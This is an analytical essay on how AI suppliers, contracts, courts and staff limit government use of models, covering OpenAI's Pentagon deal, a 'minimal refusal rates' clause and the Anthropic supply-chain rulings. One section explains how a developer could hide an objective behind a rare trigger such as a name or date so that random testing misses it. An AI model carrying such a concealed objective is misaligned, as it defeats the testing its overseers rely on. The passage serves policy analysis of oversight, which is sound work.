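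OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the government cannot loosen the limits by changing those laws or policies. The published text supports this only in part, because it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date (January 2023) but elsewhere refers only to "applicable law". On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

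OpenAI relies more on technical control. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own filters, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It says these arrangements let it check for itself whether the Pentagon has crossed a red line, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

Anthropic had none of these technical powers over Claude Gov. The Pentagon expelled Anthropic for fear that it would interfere with operations, then signed with OpenAI, which was much better placed to do so. Pentagon officials may have cared most about the principle that only the law should limit them, or they may simply have trusted OpenAI more. Lin found that, by the end of the case, distrust was the government's only remaining reason that applied to Anthropic in particular.

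| Layer | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Looser than the public's, with two firm prohibitions | All lawful purposes, with three red lines tied largely to existing law |
| Filters | A monitor that records risk scores and cannot intervene | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Refusals | Apparently fewer than in the commercial model | Disputed |
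| Supplier's view of how the model is used | No access to prompts | Filters and cleared staff |
| Moral advice | Hardly discussed | Hardly discussed |

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon seems to have asked OpenAI to change the model as well as the contract. The Intercept obtained a contract document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document requires OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify a rate or which kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

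OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft and says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

There are reasons for some doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing marked this one as a draft. In a separate paper signed on 6 February, OpenAI and the government accepted a contract version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text.

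OpenAI's public statement of 28 February differs from the document. The company says it will not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and remains unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. It adds that other laboratories have reduced their safeguards and rely mainly on usage policies, which is roughly how Lin describes Claude Gov.

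Both accounts could be true. A model can have safety training and filters and still refuse less often than ChatGPT, which declined when The Intercept asked it to rank targets for drone strikes. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the signed text or tests of the model. The document is good evidence that somebody at the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model, but it does little to show that OpenAI built one.

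The "minimal refusal rates" clause covers only how often a model refuses. A buyer can request fewer refusals in one line of a contract and check the result by counting them. A housing minister who wanted a model to advise that clearances were justified would have to describe the judgement he wanted, supply examples and decide how to test it. The clause requires none of this, so a model could satisfy it and still advise a general that a strike was disproportionate.

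### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that it had misused section 3252 of the military code, a supply-chain law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael.

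Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war, as Michael had warned it might. Once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed a Claude model, the model does not change, and Anthropic has no access through which to alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using.

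The ruling protects a supplier from punishment for refusing, but it does not require anyone to keep buying from that supplier. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI company it liked.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a second Pentagon designation, this one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions when it deliberately trains the model to refuse certain tasks. In the words quoted by ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant subversion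 or deception, not a company's open enforcement of known limits on its own product.

The majority's argument applies to what the developer has trained into the model as well as to usage terms. If that reading is right, the Pentagon could probably exclude any supplier whose model might decline lawful military work, so companies that want military customers have a reason to train such refusals out. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

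Lin's findings weaken the fear that a company will switch a model off during a battle. They do less to address the fear that an unchanged model will refuse in a situation nobody thought to test. That risk comes from the model's own disposition rather than from filters or contracts, and it exists with every supplier.

The appeal decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in military work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government. The decision may not last. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases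 since 2018.

Refusal was expensive for Anthropic in the meantime. The company gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A surge in public use of Claude was some compensation, though Harris and Cho, who mention it in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, also mention caution among contractors. A company that sells mostly to the public may be able to afford to lose a government customer, but one that depends on government contracts will find it much harder.

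### Staff

On 13 March a group of employees from rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic. Retired military officers, former judges and Catholic theologians also filed briefs or asked to. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and in September it ruled against Anthropic.

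The employees' brief does not seem to have changed their own companies' dealings with the Pentagon. OpenAI had signed its classified agreement two weeks earlier, and Google had one by May. Members of the public also protested against OpenAI's contract on 6 March, displaying "killer robots" in front of the Capitol. OpenAI had already announced its extra clause on surveillance, which it attributes to its talks with the Pentagon.

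Employees can refuse to do the work, but how much this matters depends on how many of them the buyer needs. Suppose that 95% of qualified engineers refuse to train an adviser that ignores evicted families. If 10,000 engineers can fine-tune an open-weight model, 500 are still willing, and the ministry needs perhaps five. If only 1,000 have helped to pretrain a large model, 50 are willing, and a project that needs 200 cannot go ahead. These figures are invented, but fine-tuning does need fewer people than pretraining, and more engineers can do it. Staff refusal could therefore seriously delay a state that wants a new frontier model, but would barely slow one that wants to alter an existing model.

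One unhappy engineer can still cause a good deal of trouble by talking. A thousand training examples that leave out the families are a detailed written record of what the minister wanted, so if the minister fears that an adviser's objection might leak, he should probably fear a leak of the training data more. Fear of publicity may deter elected ministers even when they could easily replace anyone who resigned.

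A supplier's employees can influence a different decision, whether to sell. If a company depends on a few hundred researchers whom its competitors would gladly hire, it cannot ignore a threat by many of them to leave. They might persuade it to refuse the sale, but the customer could then buy from another company whose staff did not object.

### A model that will not train its successor

Refusals trained into a model remain when its weights are moved, unlike a supplier's other controls. If a developer trained a model not to help anyone take power illegitimately, the model might still refuse when a state runs it on its own computers.

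A model's refusal would be useful only if the model recognised what a request was for. A plan to arrest judges is easy to recognise, but a request to fine-tune a small model on a file of housing plans looks like ordinary office work, even if the purpose is to give a minister an adviser that never objects. The engineers can describe the job in neutral terms or ask for help with one piece of code at a time. A model that refused all such requests would also refuse many honest customers.

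Legitimacy is also hard to judge. The minister may have won an election and obtained every permit he needs. If his contract allows "all lawful purposes", he would say that the law already settles what is legitimate and that the model should not apply a stricter standard. A model with a looser standard would defer to him even if his government had rewritten the law for its own benefit.

Even if a model judged legitimacy well and refused firmly, its refusal would do little to stop the training. Engineers fine-tuned models before AI agents could help them, and can do it again. They can also ask a different model, or remove the refusals from an open-weight copy, as the Swiss team did for its safety tests. A refusing model is an obstacle mainly to someone who depends on it, such as a ruler who has replaced his engineers with AI agents. He would have the same problem with the model that earlier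 rulers had with reluctant officials, unless he had kept an older, compliant copy.

A model's refusal to help train other models is most valuable while every model capable of the work would decline it. Once a state has a compliant model that is good enough to do the work, later models' refusals matter much less.

### Looking for objectives a developer has hidden

In the memorandum, Michael also called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. By the end of the case before Lin, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic and to any contractor that builds a ministry's private adviser.

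The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before using it. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. This is a good way to find frequent faults, but it can miss rare ones. If a model favours its maker's interests on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has only about a 10% chance of including such a prompt (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). The testers would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance.

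Someone who hides an objective can make it show even more rarely, such as by training the model to act on it only when a particular name or date appears. Testers might then never find it with random prompts, however many they tried. They could examine the model's internal activity or its training data instead, but a supplier may not let them see the data, and a ministry may have nobody who knows what to look for.

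Changing supplier does not solve this problem, because the buyer cannot see what went into the new model either. A ministry that does the training itself knows more, but it still has to trust whoever pretrained the model it started from.

### What the law can stop

When a contract allows all lawful uses, the law becomes the main limit on the buyer. In the OpenAI agreement, the relevant laws include the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military in law enforcement. Amodei complains that such laws do not anticipate what AI can do in surveillance. Officials may lawfully gather scattered facts about millions of people, and AI can put them together in a way no staff of human analysts could.

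The two American courts ruled on how the government may treat a company that refuses, but not on what values a government's model must have or whether the military may train its own. The D.C. Circuit left the balance between an overcautious model and an unconstrained one to the President and the Secretary of Defense, so in that court's view the official who wants the more compliant model is also entitled to judge whether it is too compliant.

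AI laws can also fail to cover private advisers. China's rules on generative AI, for instance, exempt organisations that do not offer their models to the public. To regulate a minister's private adviser, a legislature would have to write rules for models used in-house and give an inspector access to systems that the government may prefer to keep secret.

The law can more easily constrain what the minister does with the advice. Even without knowing about the adviser, a court can halt the clearance if officials gave too little notice or ignored the village council's title to the land. This gives the families some protection, but only if the judges are independent of the minister and the families find a lawyer in time.

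### What a rich state gains by changing supplier

A supplier's usage terms are the easiest form of refusal to get round, as long as another capable supplier will accept the buyer's terms. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from getting AI on the terms it wanted.

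Removing Claude had drawbacks for the Pentagon. According to Anthropic's complaint, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove it. The government's interest in Mythos suggests that it still wanted some of what Anthropic could offer. A state that is in a hurry, or that needs an ability only one company has, may accept that company's terms.

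Changing supplier also avoids objections from one company's staff, because the work moves to people who have not objected. It avoids a model's trained refusal only if another supplier's model will accept the same request. If every available model refuses, the state has to commission a special version or obtain weights that it can retrain. The Pentagon can offer $200 million for a special version, but a small country's housing ministry probably cannot. Suppliers will not much fear the ministry's threats either, so it is more likely to use an open-weight model.

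A refusal by a foreign government is harder to escape. When the United States restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, a foreign ministry could have turned to another American company, but the US government could have restricted that company too. The ministry would have been safer with a supplier in another country, or with weights it had already downloaded.

Changing supplier affects moral objections least, because suppliers' terms differ more than their models' everyday values seem to. A minister who switches may find a supplier whose terms allow him to plan the clearance, and a model that does not refuse. The model's answers will probably still include the objection that the families have nowhere to go, and to remove it he has to change the model's training.
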